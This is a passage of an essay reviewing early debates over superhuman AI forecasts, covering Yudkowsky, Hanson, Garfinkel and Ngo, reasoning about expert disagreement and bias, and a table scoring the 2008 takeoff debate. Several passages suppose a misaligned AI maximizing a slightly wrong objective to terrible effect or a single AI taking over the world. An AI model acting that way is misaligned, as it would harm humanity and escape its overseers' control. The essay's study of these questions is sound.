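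It seems fair for a small group to discount expert disagreement on some questions. Few AI researchers in the 2000s had published anything on what a superhuman AI would do, and knowing how to make a program recognise speech doesn't help much in predicting that. But they knew a great deal about how hard it was to make progress in AI, so their doubts should have counted for more on when such an AI would arrive than on how dangerous it would be.

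Even very weak evidence adds up if there is enough of it. Suppose each researcher's doubt has a likelihood ratio of 0.95. A hundred independent doubts would multiply the odds by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and lower a believer's probability from 90 per cent to 5 per cent. The researchers had similar training and read the same journals, so their doubts were far from independent. The true effect must have been smaller, but nobody could say by how much.

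People who find an idea absurd rarely spend years on it, so the people who had studied superhuman AI most closely had mostly found it plausible from the start. If a small group counts only the opinions of people who have studied the question, it is largely counting the opinions of its own members.

In August 2010 a LessWrong member called multifoliaterose applied the argument to Yudkowsky himself in "The Importance of Self-Doubt". He argued that people tend to overrate the importance of their own work, and that Yudkowsky had not guarded against this. He thought nobody could reasonably consider himself the most important person in history without having already visibly changed humanity's fate. Yudkowsky replied that multifoliaterose was trying to learn about the world by asking which thoughts resemble delusions of grandeur.

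Both had a point. If a single project is ever going to decide humanity's future, someone will be working on it, and a rule against believing this about one's own work would lead that person to the wrong conclusion. But nearly everyone who has believed such a thing about themselves has been wrong, so that person would need very strong evidence to believe it.

During the same dispute, multifoliaterose put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical part in a successful Friendly AI project below one in a billion. Hardly anyone can be that sure of anything about the future. Multifoliaterose was urging Yudkowsky to doubt himself but didn't apply the same doubt to his own estimate. Yudkowsky often complained that people used self-doubt selectively in this way.

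### A sceptic who had read the arguments

Yudkowsky could not claim that every sceptic had failed to examine the question. Aaronson had worked on AI as a student and had been reading Overcoming Bias for two years when he wrote *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a response to Kurzweil's book. He agreed that superintelligent AI broke no known law of physics, but gave five reasons why he didn't spend his life worrying about it.

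Most importantly, nobody could yet answer much easier questions that would have to come first. In his own field, people often state a problem with perfect clarity and still have no idea how to solve it, and he had learned not to guess how long a solution would take. He also suspected that people who got closer to such a distant goal would find an unexpected reason why it was the wrong one.

His third reason was that other people were already working on the subject, which left him free to do something else. His fourth was the Doomsday Argument, which uses probability to suggest that humanity may not have a long future. His last reason was his experience of AI research, which included programming robots to pass a ball. If forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI needed "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

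Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight had looked fifty years away or impossible both when it was a hundred years away and when it was five years away. Wilbur Wright, for example, said he told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

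If experts would be pessimistic whether or not success was close, their pessimism is hardly evidence that it is far off. But that is no reason to expect AI soon. It leaves a very wide range of possible dates, which counts against Yudkowsky's old forecast of 2008 as much as Aaronson's guess of millennia. Aaronson's guess is also hard to reconcile with his own rule against guessing.

None of the five reasons implies that a superhuman AI would be safe. Aaronson saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the Singularity, just as he thought others should probably worry about asteroid collisions. So a small group can have a good reason to continue even if it doesn't think it is probably right. Aaronson himself took leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

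### Two people who accepted the theorem

Hanson and Yudkowsky should have been as able as anyone to reach agreement in the way Aumann's theorem describes. Both accepted the theorem, Hanson had extended it, and Cowen and Hanson had thanked Yudkowsky for comments on their paper. The two argued for about a month in late 2008, each knowing well what the other thought, and they still disagreed.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that people find it very hard to work out why they believe things. He wrote that he had exhausted himself on a walk trying to identify the reasons for his own view of how much AI would depend on large insights. Neither he nor Hanson could do this for the other. Yudkowsky also doubted that Hanson had given his real objection. Hanson had complained that Yudkowsky relied on untested concepts, but Yudkowsky thought Hanson's own model of growth with intelligent machines was no better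 tested.

Two days later he worked out what should happen when two people don't fully trust each other's reasoning. Suppose you are both guessing whether a fair coin came up heads. Your arguments seem to favour heads by 40 to 1, but you know you can be irrational, so you count them as only 4 to 1. The other person thinks this is still too generous and counts them as 2 to 1. If she then gives heads 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3, her own evidence must be worth 1 to 6. If you trust her evidence, and also trust your own figure of 4 to 1, the odds are 4 to 6, and you should say 40 per cent. (Yudkowsky gave 57 per cent, which seems to be a slip.)

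So you still disagree, even though neither of you has hidden anything. The remaining question is how far she should trust you. You know more about your own reasoning than she does, but you also have a stronger motive to overrate it. Yudkowsky thought that arguments at this level trail off "into psychoanalysis and noise".

He listed three reasons you might give for continuing to disagree: the other person is clearly making flawed arguments, ignoring yours, or trusting themselves too much. He then pointed out that creationists use all three against scientists.

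Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed bringing in a referee. Hanson suggested Garett Jones, an economist who studied intelligence and growth, and Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson and Jones had already talked about the subject. They had not discussed Yudkowsky's ideas, but Jones had read Hanson's growth paper and liked it. Yudkowsky said he did not cite the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman in his own support because he had already influenced some of Cheeseman's opinions. They were right to worry about this, because agreement from a referee who has already absorbed one side's views is not independent evidence.

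In "Disagreement Is Near-Far Bias" (January 2009, reprinted in Arjun Panickssery's collection *Our Thinking*), Hanson offered a general explanation for disagreement. He argued that people see their own opinions close up, with the arguments and evidence behind them, but see other people's from a distance, as products of background, interests or bias. They know in principle that they have interests too, but assume they have already corrected for them, a mistake Hanson had warned about when he opened the blog. In 2010, after reading some new experiments, he added that people seem willing to learn from strangers about small matters but not about ones they consider important. If so, people are especially unlikely to defer to others about the fate of humanity.

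Hanson's explanation fits some of what he and Yudkowsky wrote about each other. Hanson described Yudkowsky's view of the future as an inspiring saga about a few geniuses who make a god, and Yudkowsky thought Hanson saw the future as an economist would. But the explanation applies equally to both of them, so it can't show who was right about AI.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, arguing that institutions often reward experts for something other than being right, so a careful outsider can sometimes do better than the official advice. He also thought such an outsider could often tell which side to believe when experts disagree.

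In his review, also in *Our Thinking*, Hanson accepted the first claim. A driver with a GPS can do better than the official road signs, for example, because officials sometimes choose signs that keep traffic away from residents who complain. But to pick the right side in a dispute between experts, an outsider has to be better than those experts at judging whose reasoning to trust. Yudkowsky thought that knowing Bayes' rule and practising techniques against bias were signs of this ability. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had given no evidence for this.

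Yudkowsky argued in defence that about 10 per cent of undergraduates in many experiments don't show the bias being tested, so matching them should not be very hard. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the students who avoid one bias may not be the ones who avoid another.

Hanson said that Yudkowsky had learned to avoid disagreeing with two associates he greatly respected, but was not much inclined to do the same with the rest of humanity. Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky believed he and his circle cared more about the truth than other people did, and remarked that many sides in many disputes say the same about themselves. He accepted that people who hope to make a big advance may have a better chance if they assume they reason unusually well. Assuming this may help a researcher, but it doesn't give other people a reason to believe the researcher's conclusions.

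## What can an accusation of bias prove?

Some people call the Singularity the "Techno-rapture". In the Rapture that many American evangelicals expect, God rescues the righteous and leaves everyone else to suffer. In the technological version, people who adopt life extension early live long enough to copy their minds into computers, and the rest of humanity may be left behind.

James Hughes, a sociologist who had run the World Transhumanist Association, examined the resemblance in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it. He found it in Christianity, Islam and Buddhism, and also in revolutionary Marxism, which promised a paradise on supposedly scientific grounds. He thought it could distort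 people's judgement of real dangers in four ways:

- Utopian optimism is too much confidence that everything will turn out wonderfully.
- Apocalyptic pessimism is too much confidence that it will end in disaster.
- Fatalism is the belief that nothing people do can change the outcome.
- Messianism is the belief that a particular person, group or project has a unique part to play.

Messianism comes closest to what critics said about Yudkowsky. If AI is about to destroy or save the world, the few people who saw it coming are among the most important who have ever lived, whatever universities think of them, and that is pleasant for them to believe. In 2002 Yudkowsky went from expecting a benevolent superintelligence to expecting a deadly one, but he still thought the outcome might depend on a small project like his own. A wish to matter could explain both beliefs, so his change of mind doesn't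 refute the charge. Fatalism fits him badly, since he wrote *The Plan to Singularity* to change the future.

Hughes also described a symptom that outsiders can check. People with a messianic bias want approval for their own mission and take little interest in winning public support for a policy. The Singularity Institute did put its early effort into building a safe AI itself, and very little into laws or treaties. But this too has an innocent explanation, because no government in 2001 was likely to regulate a machine that most experts thought was impossible or far away.

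Hughes did not claim to have proved the believers wrong. He said he wasn't judging the evidence for rapid technological change, and that a realistic assessment might justify great optimism or great pessimism. For example, apocalyptic anxiety was reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis, and some individuals really have played a unique part in history. He advised people who think about catastrophes to ask whether they are ignoring other explanations and outcomes.

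He even thought millennial fears could be useful. In the late 1990s, writers warned that old software, which stored years as two digits, would fail in 2000. Some Christians saw a sign of the end times, and other people bought guns and generators. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and little went wrong. Many analysts believe the repairs prevented serious failures, but people still argue about how much of the work was necessary.

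Almost any forecast of an enormous change looks like a millennial story, with an old world that ends, a new one that begins, and a few people who noticed early. Warnings about nuclear war follow much the same pattern. A true forecast of superhuman AI would resemble the Rapture about as closely as a false one, so the resemblance is hardly evidence either way.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about the journalist Joel Garreau, who seemed to him to regard a gradual rise in machine intelligence as a more mature idea than a sudden one. Yudkowsky called this literary criticism. He argued that a reviewer might dismiss a novel about an asteroid strike as naive and apocalyptic, but that someone would have to study astronomy, not literature, to estimate the yearly chance of a real strike.

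### Why a sceptic might underestimate the danger

The Overcoming Bias writers also used bias to explain why people ignored them, starting with availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams prevent the small floods, so people take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood then does so much damage that the average yearly loss goes up. Yudkowsky thought people would tend to underestimate the chance of an extinction because nobody remembers one.

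But availability can also make people overestimate a danger. In one study, people thought accidents killed as many people as diseases did, when diseases killed about sixteen times as many. In another, such mistakes closely matched selective reporting in newspapers. Killer robots are at least as memorable as accidents, and Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. The absence of remembered extinctions pushes estimates of AI risk down, and the films push them up. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

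People sometimes asked Yudkowsky why, if a risk to all humanity was real, so few were doing anything about it. Part of his answer came from experiments in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep under a door. Of subjects who were alone in the room, 75 per cent reported the smoke. In groups of three, someone reported it only 38 per cent of the time, apparently because each subject saw the others looking calm.

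A silent group can be weaker evidence of safety than one silent person. If there is smoke, a person alone stays silent 25 per cent of the time, and a group of three stays silent 62 per cent of the time. Assuming that nobody raises the alarm when there is no smoke, one person's silence favours "no smoke" by 4 to 1, and the group's by only 1.6 to 1. Perhaps AI researchers who said nothing about superhuman AI were watching one another in this way. But others had explained why they doubted it, and the experiments give no reason to discount their explanations.

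### Absurd predictions

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, accepted that people are usually right to reject a claim because it sounds absurd, such as the claim that an egg will unscramble itself. He thought it was a mistake when they knew of underlying laws, or had other abstract evidence, that ought to override their first reaction. Most things fall, for example, but anyone who can do the calculation knows that a helium balloon will rise. In 1913 prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly because he had said it would soon be possible to send a human voice across the Atlantic.

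Calling predictions absurd also fails when ordinary life changes so much that present ideas of what is normal are no guide to the future. Yudkowsky thought this happened about every fifty years. He claimed that over the last few centuries, calling predictions absurd had worked worse than "maximum entropy", or treating all possibilities as equally likely.

A commenter objected that he was looking only at absurd-sounding things that had happened. The commenter remembered a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which had come true or nearly so, and thought a sense of the absurd was much better than complete ignorance.

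The logarithmic score shows what Yudkowsky would have needed to prove. Suppose "absurd" means a 1 per cent chance. Giving that chance to every absurd-sounding prediction scores worse than giving each one 50 per cent only if more than about 15 per cent of them come true. Yudkowsky didn't count the failures, and lists of misunderstood inventors rarely include failures such as the people who sold perpetual-motion machines. A weaker version of his claim is easier to defend. If even 10 per cent of such predictions come true, people who give them 1 per cent are much too sure they are false, and their average penalty is 0.68 bits, compared with 0.47 for saying 10 per cent.

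Nobody has time to investigate every strange idea, so people need some way to decide what to ignore. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers someone who hears about evolution and decides that monkeys turning into humans is too absurd to think about any further. That person has made a mistake, but it is hard to state a rule that would have prevented it without also requiring him to investigate every crank theory. A partial answer is that he can decline to investigate a claim without giving it a probability near zero.

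### Two hundred thousand birds

Scope neglect is a failure to care much more about a problem when it gets much bigger. Researchers told people that birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked how much extra tax they would accept to cover the ponds with nets. On average, they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Other studies that Yudkowsky cites found the same kind of result:

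| What the researchers varied | Increase in size | Increase in what people would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Birds saved | 100 times | 10 per cent |
| Wilderness areas protected | 57 times | 28 per cent |
| Yearly deaths from chlorinated drinking water | About 600 times | About 4 times |

Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues thought that people picture one exhausted bird, soaked in oil, and offer an amount that matches how the picture makes them feel. Another explanation is that people pay for the satisfaction of having helped, so they offer about the same amount however many birds there are. If people respond to human deaths in the same way, human extinction will not seem much worse to them than an ordinary disaster.

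The bird study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1994 that the questions also described the deaths as a share of all the birds: much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent, or about 2 per cent. People who went by the percentages had good reason to give similar answers. The drinking-water result is harder to explain away. If the effect is steady across the range, each tenfold increase in deaths raised the amount people would pay by only about 65 per cent.

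Even if all these results are sound, they measure what people would pay to prevent a harm, not how likely those people think it is. Scope neglect may explain why someone who gives AI a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone does nothing about it, but it cannot show that 5 per cent is too low.

### "More than fifty years away"

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute from 2011 to 2015, often talked to leading computer scientists. They generally agreed with him that the future was very hard to predict, but then told him confidently that some difficult technology was more than fifty years away. In *Overconfident Pessimism*, Muehlhauser (2012) argued that these claims were inconsistent, and that if the scientists knew so little, they should have allowed for both earlier and later dates.

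One of Muehlhauser's examples was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Muehlhauser counted eighteen years from then to the first nuclear reactor, but 1951 was when a reactor first generated electricity. Fermi had a reactor running in Chicago in 1942, nine years after Rutherford spoke. Muehlhauser thought people like Wilbur Wright concentrated so hard on the difficulties that they made the mistake Yudkowsky had seen in Aaronson, taking their own ignorance as evidence that a solution was far off.

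Whether the scientists really contradicted themselves depends on how sure they were. Suppose someone has no idea when a technology will arrive and gives it a 1 per cent chance each year. The chance that it takes more than fifty years is then:

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61

So a person who knows very little can reasonably say it will *probably* take more than fifty years. To be 95 per cent sure of that, they would have to put the chance of it happening each year at about 0.1 per cent, and they could hardly know that about something they call unpredictable.

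Muehlhauser first accused the scientists of overconfidence. A commenter asked how he could say so without counting the pessimistic predictions that had come true. He agreed, withdrew the accusation, and added a note saying he couldn't draw that conclusion without knowing how accurate their other predictions had been. Other commenters thought he had picked convenient examples. One pointed out that five years before the Moon landing, it looked only a few years away, and another noted that there were still no economical flying cars.

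One reader suggested that the scientists were just playing the part of a sober sceptic, and that they agreed with both "We know very little" and "AI is fifty years off" because both sound responsible. This is possible, but it is another theory about why people believe something, and it doesn't help us estimate when AI will arrive.

### What a bias does to the evidence

If someone would believe a claim whether or not it was true, their belief is no evidence for it. But suppose you think a claim is 10 per cent likely to be true, and then learn that a well-informed person believes it. If such a person would believe it 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 10 per cent of the time when it is false, their belief is eight times as likely if the claim is true, which raises your probability to 47 per cent.

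Now suppose you discover that this person badly wants the claim to be true. They would believe it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 70 per cent of the time if it were false. Their opinion now favours the claim by only 9 to 7:

1/9 × 9/7 = 1/7

Odds of 1 to 7 are a probability of 12.5 per cent. Discovering the bias has removed nearly all the support that the person's opinion gave the claim, but the claim is still slightly more likely than the 10 per cent it started at before you heard from them. To push it below 10 per cent, the bias would have to make people believe the claim more often when it is false than when it is true, which is a much stronger accusation.

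If the person accused of bias also gives an argument, you can examine it without trusting them. For example, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI will keep improving if each gain in intelligence makes possible another at least as large. Whether gains follow that pattern depends on how AI works, not on his motives for making the argument.

In practice, nobody checks everything. Yudkowsky noted that anyone who reads a paper calling some catastrophe impossible is trusting its authors to have checked their equations as carefully when they liked the answer as when they didn't. Biased people can also leave out evidence against their view without saying anything false. So an accusation of bias can be a good reason to look for what is missing, as long as somebody then looks for it.

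Bias also matters more when a claim comes with little argument. Yudkowsky's forecast of a Singularity around 2008 rested largely on his belief that he could build the AI himself. Other people could not check that belief, so they had to decide how far to trust him, and his motives were highly relevant to that decision. His motives are less relevant to his later claim that a superintelligence would be deadly by default, because he gave reasons that others can examine.

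### Knowing about biases can make people worse

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge studied how people react to arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants with strong views rated arguments for their own side as stronger, even when the researchers encouraged them to be objective. These participants argued against the opposing case and accepted the supporting one without much criticism. When they could choose what to read, they chose arguments they already agreed with.

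These people disagreed more after reading both sides. The effect was strongest in those who began with the strongest opinions and those who knew the most about politics. The more knowledgeable readers seem to have had more ways to find fault with what they disliked.

Similarly, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2013), Americans who understood science better were more divided about climate change than those who understood it less. But in three large survey experiments published in 2018, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found that people generally moved slightly towards the evidence they read, whichever side they had started on. The evidence that people judge opposing arguments more harshly is stronger than the evidence that reading both sides drives them apart.

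In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Yudkowsky (2007) used Taber and Lodge's results to warn his own readers. He recalled telling his mother that experts who say they are 99 per cent sure are right only about 70 per cent of the time, then quickly adding that she should apply this to herself too. She replied, "This is great! I'm going to use it all the time!"

Yudkowsky once told a man about clever people who use their intelligence to defend what they already believe. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man sighed and accused him of being one of them, without naming a flaw in his claim. Yudkowsky called this a "Fully General Counterargument", a reply that works equally well against any claim, true or false.

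These stories are only anecdotes. Taber and Lodge measured knowledge of politics, not of biases, so their experiments don't directly show that learning about biases makes people worse at changing their minds. The danger is still plausible because people usually think they are less prone to common biases than others are (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022, *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*). Someone who learns about a new bias will therefore tend to find it in other people first.

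One comment on Yudkowsky's post described a review of Tetlock's book on political forecasting. The reviewer explained how badly the experts had done and concluded that readers should think for themselves. Another commenter replied that Tetlock had also tested undergraduates, who did worse than the worst experts. The reviewer had stopped trusting experts' judgement but still trusted that of amateurs like his readers.

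Yudkowsky repeated the warning near the end of his chapter, under the heading "A final caution", writing that every uncomfortable truth will seem to match at least one psychological error. He advised critics to find the factual mistakes that follow from such an error before accusing anyone of it, and said that if there are none, the psychology hardly matters. He thought the conjunction fallacy was a relatively safe charge because it leads the critic to list the specific details that seem improbable. An accusation of messianism does not direct the critic to anything that specific.

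His rule is good for arguments but too strict for forecasts that nobody can check yet. In 2001, a critic could not have found a factual mistake in the prediction that transhuman AI would probably arrive around 2008 or 2010. The critic could still have rightly pointed out that people's date ranges are usually too narrow.

### When a charge should change a probability

A critic who wants to change someone's estimate by alleging a bias needs to show which way the bias pushes the estimate and roughly how far. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post had met people who answered every bias with an opposite one, decided that the biases cancelled out, and kept their original beliefs. He recommended giving rough magnitudes to remove that excuse.

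The critic also has to show that the bias affects this particular judgement. The best evidence is that the judgement changes when the supposed cause changes and the facts stay the same. Most of the charges about AI fail at least one part of this test:

| Charge | Direction of its effect on the estimate | Size | Evidence that it affects this judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers enjoy feeling important | Up | Unknown | Plausible for the leaders, weaker for readers with nothing to gain |
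| Nobody remembers an extinction | Down, though films push the other way | Unknown | Indirect, from floods and causes of death |
| Sceptics reject what sounds absurd | Down | Unknown | Good only if they give no other reason |
| People neglect scope | None | Large, but for spending | None for probabilities |
| Sceptics mistake ignorance for distance | Towards later dates | Unknown | Good if they also call the date unpredictable |

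Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once you know it, does much better. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have hired someone to watch a drawbridge that could block a river and cause a flood. The city was negligent if the chance of a flood had been more than 10 per cent. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24 per cent thought it should have taken precautions. Of those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57 per cent called the city negligent.

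The direction and size of the bias are clear, at least for this case, because the two groups differed only in whether they knew the outcome. Anyone who judges a twenty-year-old prediction about AI today is in the same position as the group that knew the outcome. Trying harder to be fair is unlikely to help much, because when the researchers told a third group to avoid hindsight bias, 56 per cent still found the city negligent. A better method is to look at what other people predicted at the time, since they didn't know the outcome either.

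## How well have the early claims held up?

In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a strategy he called "death with dignity". He now thought AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Two months later Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the risks and governance of AI, went back through Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts to ask how far readers should trust him on this. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* he gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence:

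- In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010, and expected it to wipe out humanity unless AI came first.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build a superhuman AI, probably by about 2010.
- In 2008 he expected AI to improve very suddenly, in one place, without much computing power.
- By the early 2010s he was treating the arguments for AI risk as close to decisive. He later recalled putting the chance of disaster at around 50 per cent.
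- In 2016 he put a "coherence argument" at the front of his case for AI risk.
- He had never publicly taken his mixed record into account.

Garfinkel called the first two fairly clear-cut and the next three open to dispute.

The third example concerns the size of the jump. During their debate, Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky said that didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected the AI to take some years to reach a critical point, then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology. Garfinkel thought even a claim of ten orders of magnitude would need very strong reasons, and that Yudkowsky's were weak. One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that a person's genome fits into less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very long. But a short program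 may still need an enormous amount of computing power to learn anything.

Coherence arguments start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if trying to maximize the average value of some score. A capable AI would presumably choose consistently, and if its score was slightly wrong, it might do terrible things to raise that score. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorem doesn't limit what the score can measure. An AI that only twitches would get the highest possible score if the score counted twitches. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Yudkowsky had never relied on the theorem alone, and that AIs that waste resources through inconsistent choices will lose out to AIs that don't. This argument is better, but it depends on how AIs will compete, which the theorem doesn't cover.

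Garfinkel's last example is partly wrong. In his 2008 chapter on bias, Yudkowsky had already called his old 90 per cent range for AI "complete gibberish". In a 2021 dialogue, he also described a "teenaged futurist", meaning himself, who had predicted AI in 2020 and nanotechnological war before 2015. Garfinkel's case on nanotechnology is stronger. He could not find any explanation from Yudkowsky of what he had learned from expecting nanotechnology to destroy the world before he expected the same of AI.

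### What can a list of failures show?

Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He also thought there was about a 50 per cent chance he would eventually want to correct something in the post. He considered the selection fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes.

A list like this can't give a failure rate, because six misses could come from ten forecasts or from a hundred. Garfinkel gave a better reason for his choices in his later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, where he said he had meant the examples to match the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career. If someone has built his working life around a series of dramatic forecasts, how those forecasts turned out matters more than his average over hundreds of smaller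 ones. But there are only a few such forecasts, and Garfinkel already knew how the early ones had turned out when he chose them.

Garfinkel concluded that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments, but shouldn't defer to him on the size of the risk more than to anyone else who was smart and had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel himself estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

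Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, thought this conclusion was badly wrong. He wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". In his view, most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim, often because they didn't come up with the early ideas themselves. He also thought hindsight makes those ideas look easier than they were.

Ngo's second objection relies on a distinction like Hal Finney's between impressions and beliefs. If Yudkowsky states what he thinks on his own and everyone else adjusts their views toward other people's opinions, he will look overconfident even if he reasons as well as they do. If readers then trust only people with moderate views, they may be deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others.

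Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident. He wanted readers to correct for it, perhaps by halving Yudkowsky's probabilities, but still give a good deal of weight to Yudkowsky's overall picture. He thought that, for most purposes, which ideas you take seriously matters more than exactly how likely you think they are.

Shah replied that the probabilities matter a great deal to people who have to spend money. Work to stop a pandemic from killing everyone is only useful if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. A 50 per cent chance that AI will do so halves the value of the work, and a 99.99 per cent chance reduces it to a ten-thousandth. Shah had heard second-hand that the 99.99 per cent figure was Yudkowsky's. Ngo preferred to divide a budget between several people's plans, in proportion to how much you trust each person. Shah pointed out that cutting one person's share from 50 per cent to 30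 would still move a fifth of the money.

Ngo's argument works well for deciding what to read and investigate, but less well for deciding what probability to believe. Original thinkers may tend to make bold mistakes, but cranks make them too, so such mistakes aren't a sign of originality. Ngo also pointed out that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views, and Garfinkel answered with an example. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war within five years, and a crisis then persuades everyone else to raise their estimates from almost nothing to a few per cent. The early warning was useful, but that doesn't make 50 per cent the right figure.

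### Was Yudkowsky closer than the people who ignored AI?

A month before Garfinkel's review, Jotto999 (2022) complained in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky implied he was good at forecasting without having made predictions that anyone could score. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed in the comments that Yudkowsky had barely any formal record, but thought Yudkowsky had been nearer the truth than the people around him. As Kokotajlo remembered it, the usual view ten years earlier was that AI might be important but was probably 50 to 100 years away.

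The contrast with the late 1990s is even greater. Most people then would have said that superhuman AI was fantasy, and the more careful ones that it was too far off to think about. One of Yudkowsky's defenders put rough numbers on this. Someone whose middle estimate was 2020, as his was in 1999, might have given about a 15 per cent chance to the years from 2025 to 2030. A careful sceptic might have given those years 1 per cent. If smarter-than-human AI does arrive then, the penalties on the logarithmic score are:

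−log₂(0.15) = 2.7 and −log₂(0.01) = 6.6

The same event would be fifteen times as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on the sceptic's, and that would count for much more than missing the exact year.

This defence is fair but limited. Governments, companies and universities now treat AI as one of the most important subjects, and Yudkowsky was working on it full time when hardly anyone else thought it deserved attention. In a 2006 poll, some AI researchers said computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, a prediction that looks much less plausible now than it did then.

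But by 2001 Yudkowsky had moved his prediction from 2020 to around 2008 or 2010. If he then gave only a 3 per cent chance to the years from 2025 to 2030, which is a guess, his penalty would be 5.1. He would still beat the sceptic, though by much less. Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil also took the prospect of AI within decades seriously, so they share the credit. Some of his reasons were also bad. He expected AI early partly because he thought he could build it himself, and he never did.

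### Who came out ahead in the 2008 debate?

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) scored the predictions in the book of the debate, which covers 2008 to 2013. Using a single book made it harder to cherry-pick from a whole career. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether later events would have been more surprising to someone who had believed Yudkowsky or to someone who had believed Hanson. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done slightly better, though a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson.

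Paul Christiano, who had led AI alignment research at OpenAI, divided the credit differently in his comments on Jotto999's post. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on overall optimism about AI, and had been unusually right that general methods would beat engineering a separate solution for each task. He thought Hanson had done better than Yudkowsky on whether a small group could take over the world.

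This table takes the main claims up to October 2026:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | How it looks now | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI worth taking seriously? | Yes, more than almost anything | Yes, but he later thought it was probably centuries away | AI is a central concern of business and government | Settled, with Yudkowsky nearer on timing |
| Will a hand-built store of facts (Cyc) lead to AI? | No | It is promising | Leading systems don't use it | Settled for Yudkowsky |
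| Will AI or copied human brains come first? | AI | Copied brains, slightly more likely | AI is far ahead | Nearly settled for Yudkowsky |
| Insight or computing power? | A few insights, on ordinary computers | Mostly computing power and accumulated knowledge | Progress has needed vast computing power | Settled for Hanson so far |
| Architecture or content? | Architecture | Content | General designs that learn from human writing | Split |
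| Local or widespread progress? | One small team could pull away | Many firms share the gains | Several large companies compete | Favours Hanson, still open |
| How fast is the final jump? | Weeks or hours | The whole economy doubles in about a month | Neither has happened | Open |
| Will misaligned AI be catastrophic? | Yes, by default | Sudden takeover by one AI below 1 per cent | No catastrophe so far | Open |

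Scoring by surprise leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Zack Davis, another commenter on Jotto999's post, warned that explaining why your view is "less surprised" by events is not much harder than defending the view in the first place. A reader of 1a3orn's scoring compared the two debaters to astrologers, who are good at writing things that people later interpret as correct predictions.

### Computing power

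Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about how much computing power human-level AI would need. During his debate with Hanson, he guessed that a mind about as smart as a person could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously."

The present boom is usually dated to AlexNet, a 2012 program for recognising images. It ran on graphics chips, which let its developers train a much larger neural network than before in about a week. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing power used for machine-learning projects doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020. That is sixteen doublings, or an increase of about 65,000 times. Large technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips.

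One reader defended Yudkowsky with a thought experiment about sending either today's research papers or today's chips back to 2008. People given the papers might get a long way with the computers they already had, while people given only the chips would still have to invent the methods. This shows that ideas matter, which Hanson did not dispute. People also found out which ideas worked by trying them on large computers, so the papers themselves depended a good deal on the chips.

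Another reader pointed out that a laptop can run a fairly good language model once someone else has trained it. 1a3orn replied that small models were much worse than large ones, and that a laptop can't do the training, which is where the learning happens.

Yudkowsky has since attributed AI researchers' heavy use of computing power to their own limits, not to any basic fact about computers. He may be right that a cleverer person could have written a human-level AI for a 2008 machine. But he was forecasting what actual people would do, and they needed big computers.

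### Architecture and content

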